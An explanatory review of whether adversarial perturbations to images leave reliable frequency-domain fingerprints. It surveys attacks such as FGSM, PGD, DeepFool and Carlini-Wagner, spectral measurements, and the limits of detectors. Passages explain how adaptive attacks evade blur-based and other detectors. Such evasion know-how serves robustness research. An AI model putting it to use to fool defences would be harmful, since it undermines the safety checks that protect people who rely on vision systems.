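# Do adversarial image perturbations leave reliable frequency-domain fingerprints?

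## Image frequencies and what would count as a reliable fingerprint

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make a vision model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added faint patterns to photographs that AlexNet, an early convolutional neural network (CNN, a model that slides small learned filters across an image), had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every photograph in the set "ostrich". In the best-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the CNN GoogLeNet classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an unnoticeable change.

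Random noise is much less effective than computed perturbations. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that strength reduced accuracy to zero. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the difference to the way small changes add up across pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a 224×224 colour image, even though no value changes by more than ε.

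An adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, so researchers have looked for its trace in the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent fine detail. Many detectors are based on the assumption that the trace exists and is mostly in the high frequencies.

### The standard attacks

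Most experiments on this question use the same handful of attacks. What matters most for the spectrum is how much change each one adds.

A fixed-budget attack may change any pixel value by up to ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the model's error, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

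$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here J is the model's error on image x with correct label y. The panda image needed a budget of only one brightness step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) turned FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and clips the image back to within ε of the original after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that PGD is about the strongest attack possible using gradients alone. It also used PGD for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images to make it harder to fool. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in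 Open Foundation Models* (2025).

A minimal-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the model as locally linear, computes the shortest step to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (Carlini and Wagner, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016) minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once the model gives the chosen wrong label. In one extreme case, it fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

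Perturbations from the two families differ greatly in size. On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average DeepFool perturbation of 0.19% of the image's size (its Euclidean norm), against 4.7% for FGSM with ε set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of images. The FGSM perturbation is therefore about 25 times as large and has about 600 times the power, since power is proportional to the square of the norm.

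*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't need access to the model's gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models meant to resist attack, and all but one had lower accuracy than their developers had reported.

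### Magnitude, phase and two transforms

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) computes the spectrum of one image channel, meaning the grid of brightness values for a single colour. For a channel f of M×N pixels it is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{M-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{M}+\frac{vy}{N}\right)}$$

Each pair (u, v) represents a wave that completes u cycles along one side of the image and v along the other. Its overall frequency is √(u² + v²), measured from the lowest frequency, (0, 0), which plots usually place at the centre. In a channel 224 pixels wide, the highest-frequency wave along that side completes 112 cycles, alternating between light and dark once every two pixels. The inverse transform, with a factor of 1/MN, restores the channel exactly.

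F(u, v) is a complex number. Its magnitude, |F(u, v)|, is the strength of the wave, and the square of the magnitude is the wave's power. Its phase, the angle of the complex number, determines where the crests fall. If an image slides sideways and wraps around at the edge, the magnitudes stay the same and only the phases change. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) gave this insensitivity to position as a reason to look for attacks in the spectrum. They argued that perturbations vary from image to image and look random pixel by pixel, but that the same manipulation can shift the spectrum systematically.

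The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does a similar job with cosines only, so its coefficients are ordinary real numbers. For a row of N pixel values it is

$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

with λ₀ = √(1/N) and every other λ equal to √(2/N). Software commonly applies it, along rows and columns, to blocks of 8×8 pixels. Each block then yields 64 coefficients, ordered from the block's average brightness to its finest checkerboard. JPEG compression works on these blocks, which is one reason the DCT turns up so often in research on attacked images.

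"High frequency" has no agreed boundary. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, numbered the DCT frequencies from 0 to 63 and counted 33 and above as high. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) applies the term only to the outermost 15% of the frequency range. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used it only relative to natural images, whose content is so concentrated in low frequencies that almost any disturbance looks high-frequency by comparison. A perturbation can therefore count as high-frequency in one study and not in another, even when both measure much the same thing.

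### How much room natural images leave

This bias towards low frequencies follows a regular law. Averaged over many photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this law to 1987, and later measurements agree well. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies, in patches from a standard photograph collection. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives −2.0 ± 0.1 for the lower frequencies of patches cut from a single landscape.

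The power law holds even when images are drastically altered. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced every greyscale image in a collection to pure black and white, and the fitted correction to the exponent moved only from 0.19 to 0.20. The usual explanation is that scenes are collages of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law, though researchers have disagreed about whether the law comes from those sizes or from the way objects hide one another. The exponent varies with the type of image. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) notes that mammograms also follow a power law, but typically a steeper one.

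Independent random changes to pixels, by contrast, put equal power at every frequency on average. We can calculate what this means for an attacked image by assuming that one channel of 224×224 pixels has values from 0 to 1, a contrast (standard deviation) of 0.25, and power that falls exactly as A/f².

1. The variance of the pixel values is 0.25² = 0.0625. By Parseval's theorem, the power at all frequencies above zero adds up to this variance, once |F|² has the right scaling (division by 224⁴).
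2. A ring of frequencies at distance f from the centre holds about 2πf waves, each with power A/f². Summing the rings from 1 to 112 gives about 2πA × ln 112, or 29.6A. Setting this equal to 0.0625 gives A ≈ 0.0021.
3. The image's power is therefore about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ at each frequency with f = 10, and about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ where f = 112.
4. Now move each pixel up or down by 8/255, with an independent coin flip for each. The variance of this change is (8/255)² ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴. Spread evenly over 224² = 50,176 frequencies, it comes to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ at each.

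Dividing the perturbation's power by the image's power gives the following shares. For changes of ±1/255 every share is 64 times smaller.

| Frequency (cycles per image) | Added power at ±8/255 | Added power at ±1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 112 | 12% | 0.2% |

The same change is thus more than a hundred times as conspicuous at the top of the range as at frequency 10, only because the image has so little power at the top. Even there, a budget of 8/255 adds only about an eighth to the power already present, and a budget of 1/255, the size of the panda perturbation, adds almost nothing.

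The percentages are only a guide because the model is idealised. The ring sum ignores the corners of the spectrum and treats a grid as a continuum. Adding up the grid point by point gives about 33A and raises every share by about a tenth. Individual photographs also deviate from the average law. If two images' exponents differ by 0.1, their power at frequency 112, relative to frequency 10, differs by about a quarter, twice the effect of the ±8/255 change.

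Treating each pixel's change as a coin flip is the larger simplification. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the model, so changes to neighbouring pixels need not be independent, and the power can be concentrated at some frequencies and be low at others. Maiya and colleagues also point out that taking signs, as FGSM does, by itself moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. The frequency distribution of real perturbations therefore has to be measured, and in 2025 *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* still described the understanding of it as insufficient.

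### Where the high-frequency hypothesis came from

The idea that adversarial perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies predates most of the measurements. Maiya and colleagues, who reject it as a general rule, trace it to two observations. One is that people do not see the perturbations, which suggested that they consist of fine detail, since human eyes often miss it. This is weak evidence, because a gradual change in brightness across an image can also be invisible if it is faint enough.

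Simple smoothing also seemed to work as a defence. Blurring removes high frequencies and JPEG compression coarsens them, and both often restored the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise and JPEG compression made up to 80–90% of the images from their iterative attacks ineffective, but never all of them. Maiya and colleagues object to inferring from such results that the perturbations were high-frequency, because nobody can run the opposite experiment cleanly. Removing the low frequencies also removes most of what identifies the object, so a failure to recognise it is weak evidence about the attack. They add that most of the early experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32×32 pixels.

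The hypothesis is still in common use. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that feeds 51 image statistics to a classifier, starts from the premise that perturbations tend to amplify high-frequency components. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) bases its score entirely on high-frequency energy. In a control test on a photograph of peppers, adding a smooth wave with the same maximum pixel change as the attack left the score within 1% of its clean value. This kind of detector responds to the frequency of a change and hardly at all to its size.

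### Four tests of reliability

A feature of the spectrum that separates attacked images from clean ones is a spectral fingerprint. Finding one in a particular experiment is fairly easy. Whether anybody can rely on it depends on four further things:

1. The mark appears across attacks, models and datasets.
2. It separates attacked from clean images at a usable false-alarm rate.
3. It survives ordinary image processing.
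4. An attacker cannot cheaply remove it.

The first requirement is breadth, because a mark can come from a dataset and have little to do with attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors, three of which relied on principal components, another way of splitting data into patterns. One of these three looked for attacks in the later components of the image, and attacked images stood out clearly there on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They stood out because MNIST's border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had made them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. A high-frequency mark could fail in the same way, for instance by appearing only in small images or only under attacks that make the largest changes allowed.

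The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacked images that it lets through. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them attacked. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 10,000 clean images, so even if it catches every attack, about 99 of every 100 flags will be wrong. Grain from a camera sensor in poor light is another source of false alarms for detectors that use the spectrum, because it also spreads over all frequencies. In the worked example, random grain of the same strength as the coin-flip perturbation would raise the high frequencies by exactly as much.

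Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked image above a random clean one, where 50% is chance. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones no operator would tolerate. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) similarly sets the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, and it omits AUROC. The choice of measure can determine whether a detector looks reliable. Two detectors that caught about 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST needed a 40% false-alarm rate to catch 70% on CIFAR-10.

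A fingerprint should survive processing because images rarely reach a model unaltered. Websites compress them, phones resize and sharpen them, and some are printed and photographed again. Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. An attack can therefore survive a process that may well erase faint high frequencies. Losing the fingerprint is harmful only if the attack still works. Processing can also cause false alarms by giving clean images a spectrum that resembles that of an attacked image.

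Removal by the attacker is the hardest of the four to rule out. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on adaptive tests, which run a detector on attacks designed with knowledge of it. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. They consider static tests, which use attacks that ignore the detector, necessary but of very limited value on their own.

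Blurring gives very different results in the two kinds of test. In a static test, Carlini and Wagner averaged each 3×3 patch of pixels before classification, and 80% of the low-confidence attacked images were no longer misclassified. They then treated the blur as another layer of the network and attacked the combined network. The attack succeeded again, and its perturbations were on average no larger than before.

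The difficulty of evading a detector is usually measured by how much larger the perturbation must become. Against one detector that monitored a network's inner layers, Carlini and Wagner needed 34% more distortion on CIFAR-10, and the images still looked identical to the originals. Against another, which relied on randomising the network, they needed about five times as much distortion, which made evasion meaningfully harder even though the perturbation stayed invisible. Extra computing time and a lower success rate can also count as measures of difficulty.

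There is also a theoretical reason to be wary of very good results against adaptive attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, with unlimited computing time, one could turn a detector that is robust to perturbations of size ε into a classifier with similar robustness at size ε/2. Progress on robust classification has been slow. When Tramèr applied the proof to 14 published detectors, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built.

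## Direct measurements of perturbation spectra

The simplest way to measure which frequencies an attack changes is to subtract the clean image from the attacked one and compute the spectrum of the difference. Researchers can do this because they made the attacked image from a clean one they still have. The DFT and the DCT are linear, so the attacked image's spectrum is the clean image's spectrum plus the perturbation's.

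### A flat spectrum on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues measured the frequency spectra of adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They ran PGD on every test image, kept the attacks that succeeded, and averaged the magnitude of the perturbation at each frequency. Perturbations against a normally trained CNN were about equally strong at all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained CNN were strongest at low frequencies, much like natural images.

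The coin-flip model in the previous section assumed a flat spectrum, which is high-frequency only in comparison with natural images. The model therefore describes these perturbations fairly well, and the caution about camera grain applies to them too. The result for the adversarially trained model is worse for detection, because training a classifier to resist attack may also remove most of the high-frequency excess that a detector would look for.

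Yin and colleagues qualified their own result, calling the study of such statistics "not a well defined problem" because the answer depends on how the adversary constructs the perturbation. They blamed this difficulty for many false claims about detection. A recent comparison supports their caution. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works in the latent space of a generative model, the compressed representation from which the model produces images. The attack's perturbations have most of their power near zero frequency, whereas attacks that follow the gradient pixel by pixel kept much more high-frequency content in the same tests.

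### Lower frequencies on ImageNet

Results from larger photographs look different. Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its reduced version, TinyImageNet. They measured "perturbation gradients", the derivatives of the model's highest class score with respect to each pixel of the perturbation. The DCT of these gradients indicates which frequencies would change the score most. They averaged the result over each validation set while PGD attacked the model, usually a ResNet-18 (a common CNN).

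Maiya and colleagues concluded that the frequency content of an attack depends on the dataset. In normally trained CIFAR-10 models, the gradients were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them toward lower frequencies. In TinyImageNet and ImageNet models, the gradients were already in the low to middle range before adversarial training.

The paper argues from the chain rule that a perturbation's spectrum is proportional to the gradient's, which is roughly right for a small step straight along the gradient. The argument fails for FGSM and the usual form of PGD, which keep only the gradient's signs. The published plots also use histogram equalisation, a method of stretching contrast, so they show which frequencies rank higher but not by how much.

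Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, used the DeepFool attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the final perturbations. They attacked two CNNs, ResNet-50 and BiT (a scaled-up ResNet trained on more data), and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The perturbations' energy was mostly at low frequencies for both CNNs but extended across nearly the whole spectrum for the ViT.

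They took this to mean that an attacker has to affect almost every frequency to fool the ViT. But the measurement shows only where DeepFool put its changes, and another attack might succeed with fewer frequencies. For example, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that PGD attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies, 82% when restricted to high frequencies, and 81% with no restriction.

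An earlier study, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite difference between transformers and CNNs. The researchers trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD. The perturbations for every ViT had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy.

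The newest measurement seems to contradict the other ImageNet results completely. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) attacked eleven CNNs on ImageNet using PGD with a budget of 4/255. They had trained seven to imitate activity recorded in the human visual cortex, and the other four were controls. For all eleven, the perturbation's power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest.

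| Study | Quantity | Images | Attack | Result for normally trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Average magnitude at each frequency | CIFAR-10 | PGD | Flat |
| Maiya and colleagues | DCT of gradients | CIFAR-10 | PGD | High |
| Maiya and colleagues | DCT of gradients | TinyImageNet, ImageNet | PGD | Low to middle |
| Paul and Chen | DCT energy | ImageNet | DeepFool | Low for CNNs, spread out for a ViT |
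| Ortega Caro and colleagues | Average Fourier spectrum | CIFAR-10 | PGD | High for CNNs, lower for ViTs |
| Shao and colleagues | Power summed over each ring of frequencies | ImageNet | PGD, FGSM | Rising towards high |

### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of the difference between measurements comes from whether power is reported per ring or per wave. Shao and colleagues summed the power in each ring around the centre of the spectrum. A ring at frequency f contains about 2πf waves, so a flat spectrum would produce a curve that rises in proportion to f. The curve would rise even if the perturbation were somewhat stronger per wave at low frequencies, as long as the power per wave fell more slowly than 1/f.

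Where a study draws the line between low and high frequencies also matters. Maiya and colleagues count DCT frequencies below number 33 as low, using JPEG's zigzag order. Number 28, which is low by that definition, is a wave that varies only along the rows and completes 7/16 of a cycle per pixel, or 98 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. Shao and colleagues would put the same wave in their highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles. The two ImageNet results may therefore describe much the same perturbations.

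The difference between datasets looks real, though. Maiya and colleagues found it again with another CNN (VGG-16) and with an attack that limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm instead of the change to each pixel.

Image size alone probably does not explain why perturbation spectra differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The finest wave in a 32-pixel image completes 16 cycles across it, but 16 cycles is only a seventh of the maximum in a 224-pixel image. If models recognise a dog by features of a certain size relative to the dog, those features will be high-frequency in CIFAR-10 and low-frequency in ImageNet, and shrinking ImageNet photographs should make them behave like CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues trained models on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and report that the difference from CIFAR-10 remained. This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the datasets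 also differ in the number of classes and the way the photographs are framed.

The choice of attack seems to matter less among the standard methods. Shao and colleagues got very similar profiles from FGSM, PGD at three budgets, and PGD with a limit on the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that the differences between architectures persisted under four attacks besides their main one, two of them minimal-distortion attacks. No study in the table ran both PGD and DeepFool on the same ImageNet models, a comparison needed to determine how much of Paul and Chen's result is due to DeepFool.

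The reversal between transformers and CNNs is harder to resolve. It may be mainly the CNNs that change. Their perturbations tend toward high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and low frequencies on ImageNet, so a ViT with a fairly broad spectrum would look low-frequency beside them on CIFAR-10 and high-frequency on ImageNet. Patch size may contribute too. Ortega Caro and colleagues used patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide and found that smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations. Paul and Chen's ViT used 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel images, which relative to image size are about as small as the 2-pixel patches on CIFAR-10. The models also differed in pre-training. No one can say which of these differences is responsible without an experiment that varies them one at a time, so for now there is no good basis for assigning transformers a characteristic spectrum.

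### Local convolutions

Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that CNNs attract high-frequency perturbations because their filters are small. Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle: a filter that covers only a few pixels cannot respond to only a narrow range of frequencies. Take a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels in a row of N. It multiplies a wave of u cycles by

$$H(u) = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi u/N)}{3}$$

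The smoothing filter still passes the finest possible wave (u = N/2) at a third of its strength, while a filter that averages the whole row removes every wave except the constant. Small filters therefore let a network respond to high frequencies even when low ones would be enough. The paper proves a version of this for networks made only of linear convolutions, where concentrating each filter on fewer pixels shifts the combined filter's energy toward higher frequencies.

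The team then compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Networks with small filters shared across the image, the standard CNN design, had strongly high-frequency perturbations, and more so when they had more layers. Networks whose filters covered the whole image did not, nor did networks with small filters whose weights varied by position. Small filters therefore produced the effect only when their weights were shared across the image, as in a convolution.

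Another experiment tested which frequencies the networks could learn to use. The researchers hid a faint pattern, different for each class, in a narrow high-frequency ring of every training and test image. A network able to use the pattern could classify nearly perfectly. With three hidden layers, the linear network with small shared filters reached 98% accuracy, compared with 55% for the one with unshared filters and 41% for both the one with full-width filters and the fully connected one. When the pattern was at low frequencies, all four scored about 100%.

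The ViT results also fit this explanation. A ViT has one layer that works like a convolution because it processes every patch with the same weights. Giving each patch its own weights in that layer lowered the frequency of the perturbations further.

This explanation is persuasive for CIFAR-10 but incomplete, because ResNet-50 also has small shared filters, and Paul and Chen found low-frequency perturbations for it on ImageNet. Ortega Caro and colleagues themselves saw no difference between architectures on MNIST, whose images contain no useful high-frequency information. They concluded that the effect depends on both the architecture and the data, because small filters make high frequencies available and the network learns to use them if they help with the task.

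PGD fooled both the CNNs and the transformers on at least 99.7% of test images, whatever frequencies its perturbations contained.

### Training data and DeepTaster

If the training data shape the perturbations, it should be possible to work backwards from a perturbation to the data. Park, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *DeepTaster*, did this to catch people who train models on stolen datasets. The procedure runs as follows:

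1. Take 1,888 CIFAR-10 photographs as seed images, and use the same ones for every model.
2. Attack each model with FGSM and subtract the clean seed image to isolate the perturbation.
3. Compute the DFT of the perturbation and take the logarithm, which makes weak waves visible.
4. Train a classifier on the spectra from models known to have used the victim's dataset, so that it learns what those look like.
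5. Attack the suspect model in the same way, and call it stolen if more than half of its spectra match.

Park and colleagues tested the method on models trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and TinyImageNet, using three CNN architectures for each dataset. They added ImageNet models as innocent suspects in the CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests. The method was correct in all ten repetitions. Between 85% and 95% of the spectra from CIFAR-10 models matched the CIFAR-10 profile, depending on the architecture, compared with at most about 10% of the spectra from other models.

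This is stronger evidence for the role of data than the comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the attacked photographs were always the same and only the model's training differed. Still, the datasets are very unlike one another, and the result was weaker when the model had learned from only part of CIFAR-10. The method succeeded in 40% of trials with 10% of the data and in 80% with 70% of the data. For MNIST, 30% of the data was enough for perfect recognition.

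DeepTaster finds a reliable pattern in the spectra of perturbations that identifies the model's training data. This does not show that spectral detectors work, because the method never has to decide whether an image has been attacked. The pattern also complicates detection, since a detector tuned to attacks on one model may not recognise attacks on another if spectra differ this much between models.

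### The sign operation

The attack itself can also add high frequencies, through the sign operation in FGSM and the usual form of PGD. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) explains that attackers use this operation because a signed step pushes every pixel towards the limit of the budget and, in FGSM, works much better than the raw gradient. Taking the sign also discards information about which pixels matter most. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting gap between the directions of the true gradient and the perturbation.

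The effect on the spectrum is easiest to see with a single wave. Suppose the gradient is a smooth cosine that completes 10 cycles across the image. Its sign is a square wave, which jumps between +1 and −1, and a square wave is a sum of cosines:

$$\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos\theta - \frac{\cos 3\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 5\theta}{5} - \dots\right)$$

The perturbation now contains waves of 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 cycles that were not in the gradient. The original wave has 8/π², or 81%, of the power, and the new ones share the other 19%.

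Real gradients mix many waves. If their values follow a Gaussian distribution, the arcsine law gives the correlation between the signs of two pixels' gradients as (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the gradients themselves. Since arcsin ρ = ρ + ρ³/6 + …, 2/π (64%) of the perturbation's power has the same frequency distribution as the gradient. The remaining 36% spreads over a wider range. If this part spread evenly, a perturbation of ±8/255 would increase the example image's power at frequency 112 (see the previous section) by about 4%, even if the gradient contained only low frequencies.

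The sign operation can therefore leave a faint high-frequency trace, but it probably does not account for most of what researchers have measured. Shao and colleagues found almost the same profile with PGD under a Euclidean norm limit, which steps along the gradient without taking signs. On CIFAR-10, Maiya and colleagues saw high frequencies in the gradients themselves, before any sign operation. A detector that relied on this trace would also miss DeepFool, which doesn't take signs in its standard form and makes much smaller changes.

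Training also affects the perturbation spectrum, even when it does not use attacked images. Shao and colleagues found that models that were harder to fool tended to have a smaller share of perturbation power between 56 and 112 cycles (rank correlation −0.81) and between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67). They tended to have a larger share between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98) and below 3.5 cycles (0.87). The spectrum therefore does not simply shift from high to low frequencies as robustness increases. Training models directly to favour low frequencies produced only modest gains in robustness, which suggests that the altered spectrum is largely a by-product.

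### Damage relative to the clean image

The measurements so far describe the perturbation alone, but detection depends on its size relative to the image. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, using 512 ImageNet photographs attacked with AutoAttack and two forms of PGD at several budgets, against CNNs and a ViT. At each frequency they computed the change in magnitude (which they call amplitude) as a percentage of the clean image's magnitude, and the change in phase as an angle. Both changes grew with frequency, almost without interruption.

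Much of this trend comes from dividing by the clean image, so the result supports the high-frequency hypothesis less than it appears to, even though it holds across a good range of models. The power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², so their magnitude falls roughly as 1/f. A perturbation with equal magnitude at every frequency therefore causes relative damage that rises in proportion to f. Relative damage also rises with frequency when the perturbation is stronger at low frequencies, as long as its magnitude falls less steeply than the image's. The finding is therefore compatible with Paul and Chen's low-frequency perturbations for ResNet-50.

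The magnitude and phase curves both rise because the image has little power at high frequencies, so the phase curve adds less independent evidence than it may seem to. If a perturbation adds a wave with r times the magnitude of the image's own wave at some frequency, r limits the change in both magnitude and phase. In the worked example with changes of ±8/255, r is about 3% at frequency 10 and 34% at frequency 112, so the phase can shift by at most about 2 degrees at the lower frequency and 20 degrees at the higher one.

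In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of clean images with their FGSM and PGD versions, using wavelet packets, which split an image into a low and a high band and then split each of those again. After one split, the high band had changed more. After further splits, the largest changes were in what they call the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, and the band that was high at every split came third. So the greatest change is not always at the highest frequencies, even when measured against the clean image.

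Pei and colleagues used their result to try to remove perturbations. Their method keeps the low-frequency magnitudes of the attacked image because the attack has hardly altered them. This requires only that the low frequencies be relatively intact, but a detector needs the high frequencies to have some property that a clean photograph would not have.

### Without the clean original

A detector receives one image and cannot subtract the original from it. This makes the task much harder than the measured spectra suggest. Let F be the image's coefficient at some frequency and D the perturbation's. The attacked image has power

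$$|F + D|^2 = |F|^2 + |D|^2 + 2\,|F|\,|D|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two. The last term can be positive or negative. Under the same ±8/255 assumptions, an individual wave at frequency 112 may lose up to 56% of its power or gain up to 80%, depending on φ. If the phases of the perturbation are unrelated to those of the image, the gains and losses cancel on average and leave only the 12% rise calculated in the previous section. At frequency 10, single waves change by up to 6% either way, and the average hardly moves.

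A researcher with the clean image can measure each of these changes, and Pei and colleagues averaged their absolute sizes so that they wouldn't cancel. A detector that relies on average power can use only the small net rise, which it has to distinguish from ordinary variation between photographs. As the previous section showed, that variation can easily be twice as large. Detectors can use other features, such as relationships between frequencies, but a difference spectrum doesn't show whether those would work.

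A smooth mean spectrum from thousands of perturbations may hide large differences between them, which matters because a detector has to classify each image separately. In addition, Yin and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all analysed only perturbations that had fooled the model. That is reasonable for studying what fools a model, but a detector in use would also receive failed attacks.

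One could estimate the missing original by smoothing the image, then subtract the estimate and examine the remainder. It would contain the perturbation's high frequencies, but also the photograph's own edges, texture and grain.

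## Filtering experiments on convolutional networks and vision transformers

The spectrum of a perturbation shows which frequencies an attack changed, but not which of those changes fooled the model. To find that out, researchers remove, swap or restrict frequency bands and watch how the model's accuracy responds. Such experiments locate the damaging band, the frequencies through which a perturbation causes errors. A detector needs the visible band, where an attacked image differs most from what a clean photograph would contain. ("Visible" here means visible to a detector. People usually see neither band.)

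The two bands can differ because they depend on different things. Let G be the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels, D the perturbation, and P the average power of natural images, with a subscript k for the value at DCT frequency k. A small perturbation raises the error by about

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_k G_k D_k$$

whereas its power relative to the image at frequency k is D_k²/P_k. Damage thus depends on which frequencies the model responds to, and visibility on how much power photographs have there. In the worked example from the first section, the photograph has about 125 times as much power at 10 cycles as at 112. A perturbation with 50 times as much power at 10 cycles as at 112 would still be two and a half times as conspicuous at 112, even if the low frequencies did nearly all the damage.

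*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compared the DCT coefficients of 200 CIFAR-10 images before and after attacks on a VGG-19 network. Under every attack, the middle and high frequencies changed most in relative terms, while the low frequencies hardly changed. The paper uses this to explain why perturbations fool models without people noticing, but the measurement shows only where the coefficients change most, not which changes fool the model. It probably also exaggerates the high-frequency changes, because many clean high-frequency coefficients are close to zero and dividing by them gives very large ratios.

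### Low-pass filters and frequency swaps

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed clean and attacked images through a low-pass filter. The filter keeps the frequencies inside a circle around the centre of the DFT spectrum and removes the rest, which blurs the image. They gradually widened the circle and recorded the models' accuracy at each size.

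The first tests used PGD with a budget of 8/255 against four CNNs on CIFAR-10. With only the lowest frequencies present, the CNNs were equally accurate on clean and attacked images. As the circle of retained frequencies grew, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to 0%, while accuracy on clean images rose to its normal level. Accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell because a wider circle lets in more of both the object and the perturbation. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

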